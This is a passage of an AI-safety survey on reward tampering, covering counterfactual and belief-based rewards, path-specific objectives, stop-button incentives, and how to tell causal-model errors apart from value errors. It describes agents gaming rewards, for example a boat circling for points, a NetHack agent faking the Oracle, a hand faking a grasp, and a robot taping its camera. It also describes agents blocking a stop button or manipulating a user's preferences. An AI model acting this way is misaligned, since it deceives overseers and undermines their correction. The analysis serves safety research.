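Its diagram has two copies of most variables, one for what happens and one for what would have happened under $\pi^{\text{safe}}$. The agent's actions affect the actual states but not the counterfactual reward function. Under Assumptions 1 to 3, the only instrumental goal the agent may have for the actual reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one (Claim 5).

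Suppose the safe policy in the grid is to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user updates the function can predict that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds and a penalty for rocks. If the agent set both actual parameters to +1 and gathered everything, the counterfactual function would score the result at 1 − 2 = −1. It therefore gathers only the diamond.

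The agent can learn from observation how the user updates the function, but only if the user's behaviour follows the same stable rules in the actual and the counterfactual case. The design can also lead the agent to disregard a correction that the user made. Suppose a household robot breaks a vase and its owner adds a penalty for breaking things. If the robot had followed a safe policy of standing still, the vase would have survived and the owner might never have added the penalty, so the robot may disregard the penalty.

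Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the strengths of these designs in an agent that learns its reward function in a way it cannot influence and also ignores possible changes to the learning process. If the learning went wrong, the user could replace the process with one that always returns the current reward function, and the agent would have no reason to resist.

All these agents assume one fixed intended reward function. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) drops that assumption and models people whose reward functions change and whom an AI system can influence. It compares eight natural notions of alignment for this setting. Each either may fail to prevent undesirable influence or is too risk-averse to be practical.

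### Rewarding beliefs instead of observations

The repairs so far concern the reward function, and an agent could still cover a camera lens. Bill Hibbard proposed computing the reward from the agent's belief about the state instead of from its observation:

$$R_t = R(B_t;\Theta^R).$$

The belief state $B_t$ is the agent's summary of everything it has seen and done, which it uses to predict what it will see next.

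In the grid with fake diamonds, a function that counts diamonds in the observation gives 4 to an agent that has filled its view with fakes. But an agent with a good predictive model remembers adding the fakes and still believes that the real diamond is where the agent left it, so a function that reads this belief correctly gives 0. Keeping track of the real diamond helps the agent predict what it will see if the fakes disappear.

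With belief-based rewards, an agent no longer gains from tampering with its camera if it understands the effect of the tampering. The path through the lens remains, because corrupted observations still influence the belief that determines the reward.

The agent might instead tamper with its predictive model $\Theta^{PM}$. Suppose one model represents 90% confidence in state 1 and 10% in state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), while another lists the states in the opposite order and writes (0.1, 0.9). A reward function designed for the first model would misread the second and encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that considers such changes may therefore have an instrumental goal to preserve its model, according to Claim 8. The path is

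$$A^1_1 \to \Theta^{PM}_2 \to A^2_2 \to B^1_3 \to R^1_3.$$

According to Claim 9, an agent that ignores the changes has no instrumental goal to influence the model. Both claims assume a fixed reward function and a predictive model private to the agent.

Basing reward on the agent's beliefs solves the problem of corrupted observations only if the reward function can decode those beliefs accurately. Otherwise the agent may look for beliefs that the function decodes incorrectly. The observations must also sometimes reveal progress on the task, since a belief cannot contain information that the agent never received.

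The table summarises what the agents do. The last row refers to the grid with fake diamonds and the others to the grid with modifiable reward parameters.

| Agent | What it does | What it gathers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both parameters to +1 | Rocks and the diamond |
| Current-RF, considering | Avoids the user and the parameter tiles | Rocks |
| Current-RF, ignoring | Neither avoids the user nor changes the parameters | The diamond |
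| Direct learner | Visits the user as soon as possible | The diamond |
| Counterfactual-RF | Predicts what the user would have taught it under the safe policy | The diamond |
| Belief-based | Gains nothing from fakes, if the function reads its beliefs correctly | The diamond |

These are predictions about optimal agents, which Everitt and colleagues derived from the designs. They are not results of training.

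### Planning as if a path did not exist

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalises several of these repairs. It divides the state into a robust part $S$ and a delicate part $Z$. A part is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. Examples include a user's political beliefs and the program that computes the reward.

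A path-specific objective counts only the effects of an action that do not pass through the delicate part. The designer picks a default action $\bar a$ and trains the agent to choose the action $a$ that maximises the expected value of

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}.$$

This is the total reward if the agent takes action $a$ now and follows policy $\pi$ afterwards, while the delicate variables $\mathbf{Z}$ develop as they would have after $\bar a$. The training objective therefore uses the same kind of nested counterfactual that defines an instrumental control incentive. The corresponding diagram has no arrows into the delicate variables from the agent's actions or the robust state, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on those variables.

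Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it. A standard agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short path and gets 10. An agent with a path-specific objective treats the person's position as fixed when it plans. In that model the short path stays blocked whatever the agent does, so the agent takes the long path and gets 1. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, because it still responds to the delicate part of the state even though it doesn't try to change it.

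The designer can set the default by holding the delicate part at its present value, which gives current-RF optimisation, or by predicting how it would develop under a trusted policy, which gives counterfactual reward functions. The recommender that maximises predicted clicks also fits the scheme, because it holds the model of the user's opinions fixed. Decoupled approval, in which the feedback concerns a different action from the one the agent took, fits as well.

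Path-specific objectives differ from impact measures, which penalise an agent for changing something. Ward and colleagues note that a recommender with such a penalty may try to prevent its user from developing new interests. With a path-specific objective, the recommender has no reason either to change the user's preferences or to keep them as they are.

An agent can still influence a variable after its incentive to do so has been removed. Farquhar and colleagues trained simulated recommenders whose users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. A path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method makes an agent safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that side effects the agent does not aim for are unlikely to do harm. Designers must also estimate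 what would have happened after the default action. Beyond a single time step, they cannot do this from experiments alone, so they need a simulation or further assumptions.

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) explicitly builds the false model into the agent's design. The agent finds the best action in a planning world that deliberately differs from the real one, then takes that action in the real world. To make a stop button safe, Holtman leaves its effect out of the planning world. Pressing the button there does not stop the agent, so the agent has no direct incentive to prevent anyone from pressing it.

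An agent can still have an indirect incentive to block the button. Holtman imagines an agent that is rewarded for making paperclips and considers threatening people to make them help. Its planning world still contains people who know about the button, and they are more likely to give in if the agent has first blocked their access to it. The agent may then block the button because of what people believe about it, even though the button does nothing in its planning world.

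### Where the repair is made and where the error lay

Everitt and colleagues use decision theory to distinguish these repairs. Current-RF optimisation changes the utility function by scoring every state with the present reward function. Whether the agent considers or ignores later changes to its reward function is a separate choice about which outcomes it predicts. Both agents have the same utility function, but the considering agent predicts its later actions correctly, while the ignoring agent predicts them on the false assumption that its reward function cannot change.

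A designer need not fix a mistake about causes with a better causal model, or a mistake about values with a better utility function. The cleaning robot's designer was wrong about a cause, because the robot could reach its lens. The designer could change the environment by putting the lens behind glass, or change the utility function by rewarding the robot for what it believes about the room. With the second repair, a robot that remembers taping its lens would get 0 for a dirty room and 0.8 for tidying. The designer could also have the robot plan as if its lens always stayed clear. That causal model is false, but the robot would again expect 0 for taping and 0.8 for tidying. It tidies the room in all three cases.

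In the ice cream example, by contrast, the designer may know that the agent can push the person off the path. The mistake is in the reward function, which doesn't penalize pushing. A penalty of 11 would correct it, since pushing would then bring 10 − 11 = −1 and the long path would be better. The path-specific objective instead leaves the reward function unchanged and compensates for the missing penalty by giving the agent a false causal model, in which pushing never clears the path.

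## Can a causal-model error be told apart from a value error?

The designer of the cleaning robot made a causal-model error, a mistake about what influences what, because they did not know that the robot could reach its lens. The designer in the ice cream example made a value error. They knew what pushing does but failed to penalise it, so the reward function ranks outcomes wrongly even though the causal graph is right. An investigator can often tell the two errors apart by altering the environment, but not by only watching an agent in a single environment. In some cases, which kind of error it is depends on how the investigator describes the world.

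### The case for separating them

The argument that causal-model errors and value errors can be told apart starts from how a designer forecasts an agent's behaviour. The designer needs a causal model to predict the consequences of each action and a reward function to score them. An error in either can make the forecast wrong.

The argument also assumes that the causal model and the values can each be wrong alone. This is plausible because a robot's ability to reach its camera lens has no bearing on how bad a dirty room is. The two errors should also show up in different evidence. An engineer can find out how tape affects a camera without asking what the designer wants, but only the designer can decide whether a clean room is worth the electricity.

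If these premises hold, there should be cases of each error alone, of both together and of neither. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that found solutions their developers had not expected, including examples of all four combinations.

| | Reward function right | Reward function wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Graph right | AlphaGo learns to win at Go by placing stones | A boat in CoastRunners circles a lagoon for points and never finishes the race |
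| Graph wrong | Seekers in a game of hide-and-seek ride on boxes to reach the hiders | A circuit that should generate a steady wave picks up radio signals instead |

AlphaGo belongs in the table because surprise alone is not evidence of an error. In its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, it played a move so unconventional that some players suspected the operator had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, as its developers wanted.

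The hide-and-seek game rewarded seekers for finding hiders, as the researchers intended. But the simulator let an agent push itself whether or not it stood on the ground, so a seeker could climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. The researchers' intended causal graph had no arrow from a seeker pushing itself to the movement of the box beneath it.

Both errors occurred in one circuit-design experiment. Researchers used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects designs, to search for a circuit that oscillates at a fixed frequency. The algorithm produced a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers, a source the researchers had not considered. Their scoring function was also wrong. It checked stability over only two milliseconds, so it gave a near-perfect score to an output whose frequency fluctuated rapidly.

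CoastRunners fits its cell less well. The developers knew that steering affects which targets the boat hits and that targets bring points, so their graph had all the necessary arrows. But they assumed that a high score would reflect progress in the race. Three targets in a lagoon kept reappearing, and the agent scored about 20% more than human players by circling among them. Dharna and colleagues think that a different layout of targets would probably have prevented this. The developers were therefore wrong about the course as well as the reward, although they misjudged the size of an effect rather than its existence.

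Designers often reward something they expect to accompany their real goal, so many rewards depend on beliefs about the environment. A false belief can therefore lead a designer to write a bad reward function. This weakens the premise that a causal-model error and a value error can each occur alone.

In a 2021 competition for agents that play the long and difficult dungeon game NetHack, many agents trained on the game's score stayed in the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters. Winning is so rare that rewarding it alone would have taught the agents nothing. Developers therefore commonly use the score, even though it is an imperfect stand-in for winning.

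### An intervention test on the cleaning robot

Suppose the original cleaning robot, Robot A, has a counterpart, Robot B. Robot B's program gives no reward for a blank picture but a reward of 1 if there is tape on the camera. Its designer knows that tape blocks the view. The designer meant the reward to make the robot protect its camera from dust when idle, but set it too high. Both robots get 0.8 for tidying and 1 for taping, so both tape their cameras.

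Engineers now cover each lens with a raised dome that tape will not stick to. Either robot can still put tape on the rest of the camera, but the lens stays clear.

| Robot | Designer's mistake | Reward for taping, before and after | Reward for tidying | What the robot does after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Did not know the robot could block the lens | 1, then 0 | 0.8 | Tidies |
| B | Set the payment for tape too high | 1, then 1 | 0.8 | Tapes |

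Robot A gained from the tape only because the tape changed the picture. The dome cuts the path from the action through the lens to the reward, so Robot A then does what its designer expected. Robot B gained from the tape itself, so the dome makes no difference. This assumes that each robot finds its best action again once the dome is in place.

The test works because the dome changes only the suspected path. If the engineers had taken away the tape instead, both robots would have tidied. Similarly, moving the targets in CoastRunners would have stopped the circling without improving the reward function. An investigator therefore cannot conclude that the designer misjudged causes just because a change to the environment fixed the problem. The investigator needs a good diagram of the environment and a suspicion about which path the designer left out before choosing an informative change.

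Changing the reward function while leaving the environment alone doesn't distinguish the two errors either. Lowering the reward for tape would fix Robot B's behavior, but a reward function that gave 0 for blank pictures would also fix Robot A's, even though Robot A's designer had made a mistake about causes.

### When a better reward function cures a mistake about causes

The fix for Robot A raises doubt about whether its designer's error was causal. In the reward tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues call observation corruption a specific kind of gaming, in which a tampered input makes the reward function give the wrong reward. Elsewhere, they use "gaming" more narrowly, for a problem that doesn't count as reward tampering. In the wider sense, Robot A exploits a reward function that scores some inputs wrongly, which sounds like a value error.

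Both descriptions fit because one can treat the robot's reward as a function of the picture or as a function of the room and the lens together. The program gives the reward its designer wanted for every picture the designer expected it to receive. But it also gives 1 to a dirty room with a taped lens, which the designer would score 0. Whether the same program ranks outcomes correctly therefore depends on whether an outcome is a picture or a state of the room and the camera.

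Claim 7 of the reward tampering paper strengthens the doubt. The claim is that if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, then some history-based reward function avoids observation corruption altogether. History-based reward functions take as input every observation and action so far, not just the latest observation.

The proof relies on the fact that a deterministic policy fixes the agent's action after every possible history. A reward function that takes the whole history as input can therefore give reward only as long as the agent has followed that policy. In the grid with fake diamonds, for example, the function could reward only an agent that moves up one tile, walks right and then stays put, which pushes the real diamond into the goal area. An agent that detours to the tile that adds fake diamonds would lose the reward.

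The designer can write this function without knowing that the tile adds fake diamonds, or that anything in the grid can falsify the view, as long as they know that the prescribed route completes the task. A better reward function can therefore remove the effects of a causal-model error that the designer never discovers.

However, Everitt and colleagues note that a function that rewards only one policy has little practical use, since programming that policy directly would typically be easier. A useful reward function recognises the completed task however the agent got there. To write one from histories alone, the designer has to know which histories can mislead, which is the causal knowledge that Robot A's designer lacked. The better reward function therefore contains the missing causal fact, unless it simply prescribes a route.

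Claim 7 also requires observations informative enough for some policy to succeed, which is not guaranteed in random or unfamiliar environments. It does not cover reward function tampering, because a function the agent has replaced can no longer withhold reward.

### Someone has to say which part of the world is the reward function

Causal-model errors seem easier to tell apart from value errors in cases of reward function tampering, because an agent can tamper with a reward function that ranks every outcome correctly. But Everitt and colleagues point out that one cannot identify such tampering in a standard Markov decision process. To identify it, someone must first interpret part of the environment as the implemented reward function and specify the conditions that the designer assumed.

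The grid of rocks and diamonds shows what happens without that interpretation. Treat the two reward parameters as ordinary features of the state, like the positions of the rocks. One fixed function then gives the reward everywhere:

$$\bar R(s,\theta) = R(s;\theta).$$

Here $s$ is the arrangement of the objects and $\theta$ is the setting of the parameters. When both parameters are +1 and all three objects are in the goal area, $\bar R$ is 3, but the designer would give this state −1. In this description, the agent never changes its reward function. It moves to a state that this fixed function scores much too highly, which is a value error.

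Someone given only the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards would see a puzzle in which stepping on certain tiles changes what the objects are worth. Changing the rules could be a proper way to play, as it is in *Baba Is You*. They could not tell from this information whether the agent was playing such a game or tampering.

Armstrong's comparison of the reward learning and reward tampering frameworks also shows that the boundary between the environment and the user's values depends partly on the framework. If the learning process is uninfluenceable, each framework has an environment and a second quantity that the agent cannot affect. The two pairs play exactly the same role, but the environment in the reward learning framework carries more information than the one in the reward tampering framework, and the second quantity carries less.

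Telling a causal-model error from a value error requires knowing how people built the system and what they took for granted, which even a complete mathematical description of the environment and its rewards does not provide. The label is still not arbitrary, because it depends on facts that people can investigate. An implemented reward function is usually a program on a particular computer, where an engineer can find and test it, and a specification or an interview may reveal the designer's assumptions.

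### The same behaviour from a different mistake

An agent's behaviour in one environment is not enough to tell a causal-model error from a value error, even when the states and actions are agreed on. A short derivation shows that a wrong reward function can reproduce the effect of any mistake about transition probabilities.

Let $T_E$ be the true transition function of the environment and $T_D$ the one that the designer believes in. Both use the same finite sets of states and actions. The reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of each later reward. The optimal value $V_E(s)$ is the most discounted reward that an agent can expect from state $s$ onwards in the true environment. It satisfies

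$$V_E(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T_E(s'\mid s,a)\,V_E(s')\Big].$$

The best actions in $s$ are those that attain the maximum. Now define a second reward function:

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[T_E(s'\mid s,a)-T_D(s'\mid s,a)\big]V_E(s').$$

The added term is the difference between what the action really leads to and what the designer thinks it leads to, measured in future reward. If the designer's transitions were true and the reward were $r'$, each action would be worth

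$$r'(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T_D(s'\mid s,a)\,V_E(s') = r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T_E(s'\mid s,a)\,V_E(s'),$$

because the terms with $T_D$ cancel. The right-hand side is the expression inside the maximum above, so $V_E$ also satisfies the optimality equation for $T_D$ and $r'$. With $\gamma$ below 1, that equation has only one solution. $V_E$ is therefore the optimal value in both cases, and the same actions are best in every state.

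In the cleaning robot example, the robot acts once, the program scores the resulting picture, and the task ends, so $\gamma$ can be 1. A picture that counts as clean has a value of 1, and any other picture has a value of 0. Tidying has an immediate reward of −0.2 because it uses energy, and taping has an immediate reward of 0. The designer's model and the true model agree about tidying, so its reward stays at −0.2. They disagree about taping, because the designer expects it to produce a picture that shows dirt, but it actually produces one that counts as clean. The added term for taping is therefore 1 − 0 = 1.

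Under the designer's beliefs and the new reward function, tidying is worth −0.2 + 1 = 0.8 and taping is worth 1 + 0 = 1, which are the robot's actual rewards. The new function gives 1 for taping, as Robot B's program does.

An observer who knew what the robot would do in every state could therefore explain its behaviour either as maximising the right reward in a world its designer misunderstood or as maximising a wrong reward in a world its designer understood. Watching what tape does to the lens would show whether the designer's causal beliefs were true, but not what the robot gains from the tape, since Robots A and B work in the same environment and both use tape.

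A wrong reward function can produce the same behaviour as any error about transitions, but some wrong reward functions produce behaviour that no error about transitions could. For example, suppose the right reward function penalises taping and is zero otherwise. No belief about where actions lead would make taping the best choice, but a wrong reward function easily could.

Arguably, $r'$ would be strange for a designer to write, because it contains the optimal value of an environment that the designer misunderstands. This makes the alternative explanation unlikely when the agent has many choices and $r'$ has to reproduce all of them. The objection is weaker for the cleaning robot, where any reward above 0.8 for taping leads to the same choice.

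A stronger reply is that $r'$ works in only one environment. Once the engineers fit the dome, the effect of tape on the picture is what the designer believed it was. The causal explanation predicts that Robot A will then tidy, while $r'$ predicts that it will keep taping. To keep calling Robot A's problem a value error, the observer would need a new reward function after each change to the environment. The original $r$, combined with the true transitions, predicts the robot's behaviour both before and after the dome is fitted.

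### Recovering beliefs and values from choices among interventions

If one change to the environment can separate two explanations, enough changes might recover all of someone's causal beliefs and values. *Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) gives conditions under which this is possible. In the paper's model, a person ranks interventions, each of which sets one or more variables to chosen values, and conditional plans such as "if the room is dirty, do this, otherwise do that".

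They prove that the rankings satisfy five axioms if and only if one can represent the person as maximising expected utility with a particular kind of causal model. The representation consists of the causal model, a probability distribution over outside circumstances and a utility for each complete outcome. One axiom excludes causal loops, and another requires that setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing else.

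The method infers a designer's beliefs from the options the designer is indifferent between. Suppose a designer can choose between taping the camera and taping it while also making sure the picture goes blank. Indifference suggests that the designer thinks taping already blanks the picture, so the extra intervention adds nothing. Robot B's designer would be indifferent. Robot A's designer would see the two options as different, because they expect a taped camera to keep showing the dirt.

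The derivation above does not apply to such questions, because they concern combinations that never occur in the single environment. Fitting the dome to the robots was one comparison of this kind, since it separated the act of taping from its effect on the lens.

But when a person is indifferent between distinct outcomes, several causal models may fit their rankings equally well. For example, someone who does not care whether the picture is blank will be indifferent between the two options whatever they believe about tape. Halpern and Piermont show that the rankings determine the model if and only if they satisfy a stronger version of one axiom, under which exactly one value of each variable passes the indifference test.

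This limitation is serious for diagnosing tampering because designers usually care about rooms and diamonds, not about lenses and reward parameters for their own sake. Their preferences may therefore reveal the least about the variables most relevant to tampering. An investigator could try to get round this by offering the designer a bet on what the picture will show. The axioms also don't allow for uncertainty about the causal equations themselves, so they exclude a designer who is unsure whether the robot can reach its lens.

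*Subjective Causality in Choice* (2021) instead models a person who chooses an action after seeing a dataset, and represents their causal graph by how their choices depend on the data. In both approaches, the investigator needs choices from many different situations.

### One corruption function for both errors

Some researchers have deliberately set the distinction aside. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, wanted one theory that covers bad reward functions, faulty sensors and agents that hijack their own reward. They added a corruption function $C$ to the Markov decision process. If the true reward in state $s$ is $\dot R(s)$, the agent observes

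$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big).$$

In most states of the boat race, $C_s$ leaves the reward unchanged, but on the loop in the lagoon it turns a true reward of 0 into a high observed reward. In another of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In that state, $C_s$ turns every true reward into 1.

The loop is mainly a value error and the shower involves an omitted path, but the formalism represents both as a state in which $\hat R$ and $\dot R$ differ. According to a footnote in the paper, one could list the two reward functions and drop $C$ entirely. The formalism therefore records the states in which the observed reward is wrong, but not the cause of the error.

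Without further assumptions, an agent in such a process cannot work out the true reward. The paper proves this as a "no free lunch" theorem. It measures an agent by its regret, the amount of true reward it loses compared with the best policy for the environment it is actually in. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy $\pi$ is at least half that of the worst policy:

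$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M,\pi,s_0,t)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\max_{\check\pi}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M,\check\pi,s_0,t).$$

Here $\mathcal M$ is the class of possible environments, $s_0$ the starting state and $t$ the number of steps.

The proof pairs every environment with a mirror image. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the mirror image replaces each true reward $\dot R(s)$ with $1-\dot R(s)$ and adjusts the corruption so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent cannot tell the two environments apart, so it behaves identically in both.

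Suppose that over 100 steps the best policy earns a true reward of 90 and the worst earns 10. A policy that earns $G$ in the original earns $100-G$ in the mirror image, so the best total there is again 90 and the worst 10. The policy's regret is $90-G$ in the original and $G-10$ in the mirror image. These add up to 80, so at least one of them is 40 or more, half of the largest possible regret.

The household robot therefore cannot decide between standing in the shower and baking cakes. Either reward may be false, and more intelligence would not help, because the robot would observe the same rewards in both cases.

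Everitt and colleagues therefore add assumptions in the 2017 paper. For example, the designers may have ensured that the reward is correct in certain safe states, such as when the agent is back in the laboratory, and at most a given number of the other states may be corrupt. They rejected the assumption that the true and observed rewards differ only slightly, because all their examples violate it. They found that even under strong simplifying assumptions, agents that use Bayesian reasoning to compensate for corruption can suffer nearly the maximum regret.

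The cause of the corruption matters for only one of their two partial solutions. The other makes the agent choose with some randomness instead of always going for the highest observed reward. This helps when states with high reward greatly outnumber corrupt ones, whether a corrupt state comes from a bad sensor or a bad formula.

The other solution gives the agent richer data. The paper compares several ways for an agent to learn what people value, and judges learning from stories and semi-supervised reinforcement learning the safest because of the structure of their feedback loops. The robot can learn from a story it reads elsewhere that standing in the shower is worthless, and a short circuit in the shower does not alter the story. A single corruption function is enough to prove that the problem is hard, but this solution depends on where the information comes from and what can interfere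 with it, which are causal questions.

### How researchers sort real cases

Dharna and colleagues similarly divide their accounts of reward hacking into those where the reward signal is flawed and those where the reward may be reasonable but the environment has a bug or lacks a constraint that the designers left unstated. They call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because the reward and the constraints specify the task together.

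Researchers sometimes classify a case by how the developers fixed it. In one experiment, agents were supposed to learn to fight battles in StarCraft II. They learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them, and the game's own competent program took over and fought for them. The developers fixed this by changing the boundary, so the survey classifies it as a weakness of the environment. If they had added a penalty for leaving instead, the survey would have classified it as a flawed reward.

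An early version of the hide-and-seek game had no outer walls. The hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it until the game ended. The researchers enclosed the playing area and also penalised agents for leaving it. Dharna and colleagues say the case could easily have gone in either category.

Part of this fuzziness comes from classifying errors by how they are repaired, since a designer can fix either kind of error in either place. The developers' beliefs before training are a better guide. The StarCraft II researchers thought that rising rewards meant their agents were learning to fight, and they discovered the handover only when they looked at the behaviour. Their error was therefore in the causal graph, which lacked a path, regardless of which repair they chose.

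The same question would reclassify some of the survey's cases. Researchers used the judgements of people watching on a screen to train a simulated robot hand to grasp objects. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The survey lists this among flawed reward signals, although the people wanted the right thing and judged what they saw. The problem was a causal path from the hand's position through the camera image to their verdict, which the researchers blocked by adding visual cues that made depth easier to see.

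In a comparable case, a task in the game NetHack rewarded agents for reaching a character called the Oracle, several levels down in the dungeon. The reward function identified the Oracle only by its symbol on the screen. One agent succeeded in 40% of its attempts, an unprecedented rate, without leaving the first level. It ate a monster that causes hallucinations, which made other monsters change their appearance at random, and waited until one beside it looked like the Oracle.

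If the designers had not thought of hallucinations, their causal graph was missing a path from eating to the symbol. If they knew that the symbol could mislead and used it anyway, their graph was correct but their reward function was poor. The behaviour is the same in both cases, so only a record of what the designers assumed could distinguish them. Drawing the intended diagram before training creates such a record, whereas a team that reconstructs the diagram after a failure may be tempted to claim the less embarrassing mistake.

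### When people's wishes change

All the cases so far have a fixed standard for the right reward. If a system can change what its users want, deciding whether an influence is tampering requires a value judgement, even when the causal graph is beyond dispute.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* represents the user by a cognitive state $\theta$, which includes everything that affects how the user judges the system's actions. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function, and the system's actions may change $\theta$. The paper calls a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the user could come to have.

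Its main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob originally scores this at −100, but once he has become a conspiracy theorist he scores it at 100. A system that maximises the sum of the rewards Bob gives at each step will accept the initial loss if it has at least three steps, because −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. It then keeps showing him conspiracy theories, which is the best choice by his new standards, even though by his original standards it should never have started.

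Most readers will side with the original Bob. But if the same states, actions and rewards described a music tutor and a pupil who hates practising until regular practice makes it a pleasure, many people would approve of the influence. The paper makes this point by retelling the example in other ways, and concludes that the mathematical structure may not be enough to identify the correct standard. Adding $\theta$ to the state does not help, because someone still has to choose the reward function for the enlarged state.

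An investigator can still test the causal part of the question, whether a policy influences the user's reward function, without deciding whether the change is good. According to the paper, a policy has this influence if the function develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. The test therefore needs a definition of "doing nothing". For the content recommender, it might mean showing no posts or showing them in order of date, and the user's opinions could develop differently in the two cases.

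The actual diagrams for Bob's system and the pupil's tutor both contain the omitted path. Whether to call the influence along it tampering is a separate question that depends on the designer's values. A designer who says that Bob's system tampers and the pupil's tutor does not has decided whose later judgement counts.

Judging everything by the user's original wishes does not avoid this choice. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one would make him unhappy and he would come to dislike it. An assistant that maximises his initial reward function urges him to become a poet and keeps him in that life, even though his later self scores each step of it at −10. Under that objective, the assistant has a reason to change his wishes even though it is supposed to serve his original ones.

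The paper also considers a standard that favors none of the reward functions the user could have. The system may follow a policy only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every one of them. This would allow influence that the user would welcome under any of these reward functions, but in Bob's case it allows only doing nothing.

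## When the diagram of the actual environment is itself wrong

Comparing the two diagrams reveals a path missing from the intended diagram only if someone has drawn it in the actual one. Suppose a colleague checks the cleaning robot's design and notices the path through the lens, so the engineers fit a dome that keeps the lens clear. But the robot can also reach the light switch. In the dark, the camera records a black picture, and the program counts any picture without visible dirt as clean. Switching off the light carries no energy penalty, so it brings a reward of 1, while tidying still brings 0.8. The robot therefore switches off the light and leaves the room dirty. The comparison doesn't reveal this path because neither diagram has a node for the light.

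The colleague has left out a variable, just as the designer did. Anyone who draws a diagram of the actual environment can make the same kinds of omission, and nobody has a third diagram to check theirs against.

### Mistakes that experience does not correct

A wrong causal model can last as long as nobody does anything that would contradict it. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) illustrates this with a fictional tribe that performs a ritual before every sunrise because its members believe that the sun would not rise otherwise. They never skip the ritual, so they never see the sun rise without it.

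In the other story, a governor in colonial India pays a bounty for dead cobras. His causal model has no variable for people breeding cobras. He expects a utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it. But people breed cobras to collect the money, some of the cobras escape, and the governor ends up with −5. This result doesn't fit his model, so he revises the model and withdraws the bounty.

Halpern and colleagues call the tribe's situation a steady state, meaning that the best action, given a person's beliefs, produces only evidence that fits those beliefs. A robot's designer can be in a steady state too. While the robot is still learning and happens to tidy the room every day, all the records fit a diagram with no light switch. Even when the robot first turns off the light, the reward record shows a 1, which looks like success, so the designer learns of the mistake only by looking at the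 room.

### Different diagrams that fit the same data

Collecting more records does not always help, because two diagrams can fit the same records but imply different incentives. An appendix to *Agent Incentives* gives two pairs of such diagrams. In one pair, a variable $X$ copies the decision $D$, and the utility $U$ depends on $X$ in one diagram and directly on $D$ in the other.

For the cleaning robot, let $D=1$ if it tapes its lens and $D=0$ if it leaves both the lens and the dirty room alone. Let $X=1$ if the picture is blank. One program gives a reward of 1 for a blank picture, and another gives a reward of 1 for tape. If the robot tapes its lens with probability $p$, then under either program $D$, $X$ and the reward are all 1 with probability $p$ and all 0 with probability $1-p$. This holds for every policy, so even engineers who made the robot act at random could not tell the programs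 apart. To do that, they would have to change the picture while leaving the tape in place.

| Situation | Reward if $U$ depends on the picture | Reward if $U$ depends on the tape |
|---|---|---|
| No tape, picture shows dirt | 0 | 0 |
| Tape, blank picture | 1 | 1 |
| Tape, but engineers substitute a picture that shows dirt | 0 | 1 |

The robot has an instrumental control incentive on the picture only if the reward depends on the picture. This is why the dome stopped Robot A from using tape but did not stop Robot B.

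This ambiguity depends on exact copying. If the camera sometimes failed on its own, the records would include blank pictures without tape, and the rewards in those cases would show which program was running, as long as the cause of the failures had no other effect on the reward.

Random failures do not distinguish the two diagrams in the other pair, which have opposite arrows between variables $X$ and $Y$. Everitt and colleagues use this pair to illustrate response incentives. A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that some intervention on the variable would change the agent's decision. Designers usually want a response incentive on a stop button.

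Suppose a robot can see a lamp ($X$) and earns a reward for stopping when the lamp is lit and for working when it is not. The records show that the lamp is lit exactly when someone has pressed the stop button ($Y$). If the button switches on the lamp, pressing it stops the robot. If instead a timer switches on the lamp and a worker presses the button after seeing the light, pressing the button at any other time does nothing.

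The records can't distinguish these cases because any joint distribution of two variables factorises in both directions:

$$P(x,y)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x).$$

This remains true if the lamp and the button sometimes disagree. Engineers could settle the matter by checking which comes first, if the records are precise enough, or by pressing the button.

### Too many arrows

A missing arrow can hide an incentive, but a diagram that included every physical influence would be correct and of little use. The robot's motors draw current, which slightly lowers the building's voltage and so affects the computer that calculates the reward. They also warm the air and make a noise that the owner hears. The supply voltage, the air temperature and the owner's mood may then all lie on paths from the robot's actions to its reward.

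A diagram can rule out an incentive only where an arrow is missing. If nearly every variable lies on a path from an action to the reward, the graphical criterion excludes almost nothing. The number of paths also grows quickly. If $n$ variables lie between an action and the reward in a fixed causal order, and every permitted arrow is drawn, a path can pass through any subset of them, so there are $2^n$ paths. Six variables give 64 paths and 20 give more than a million, so nobody could check for each path whether the designer wants the agent to use it.

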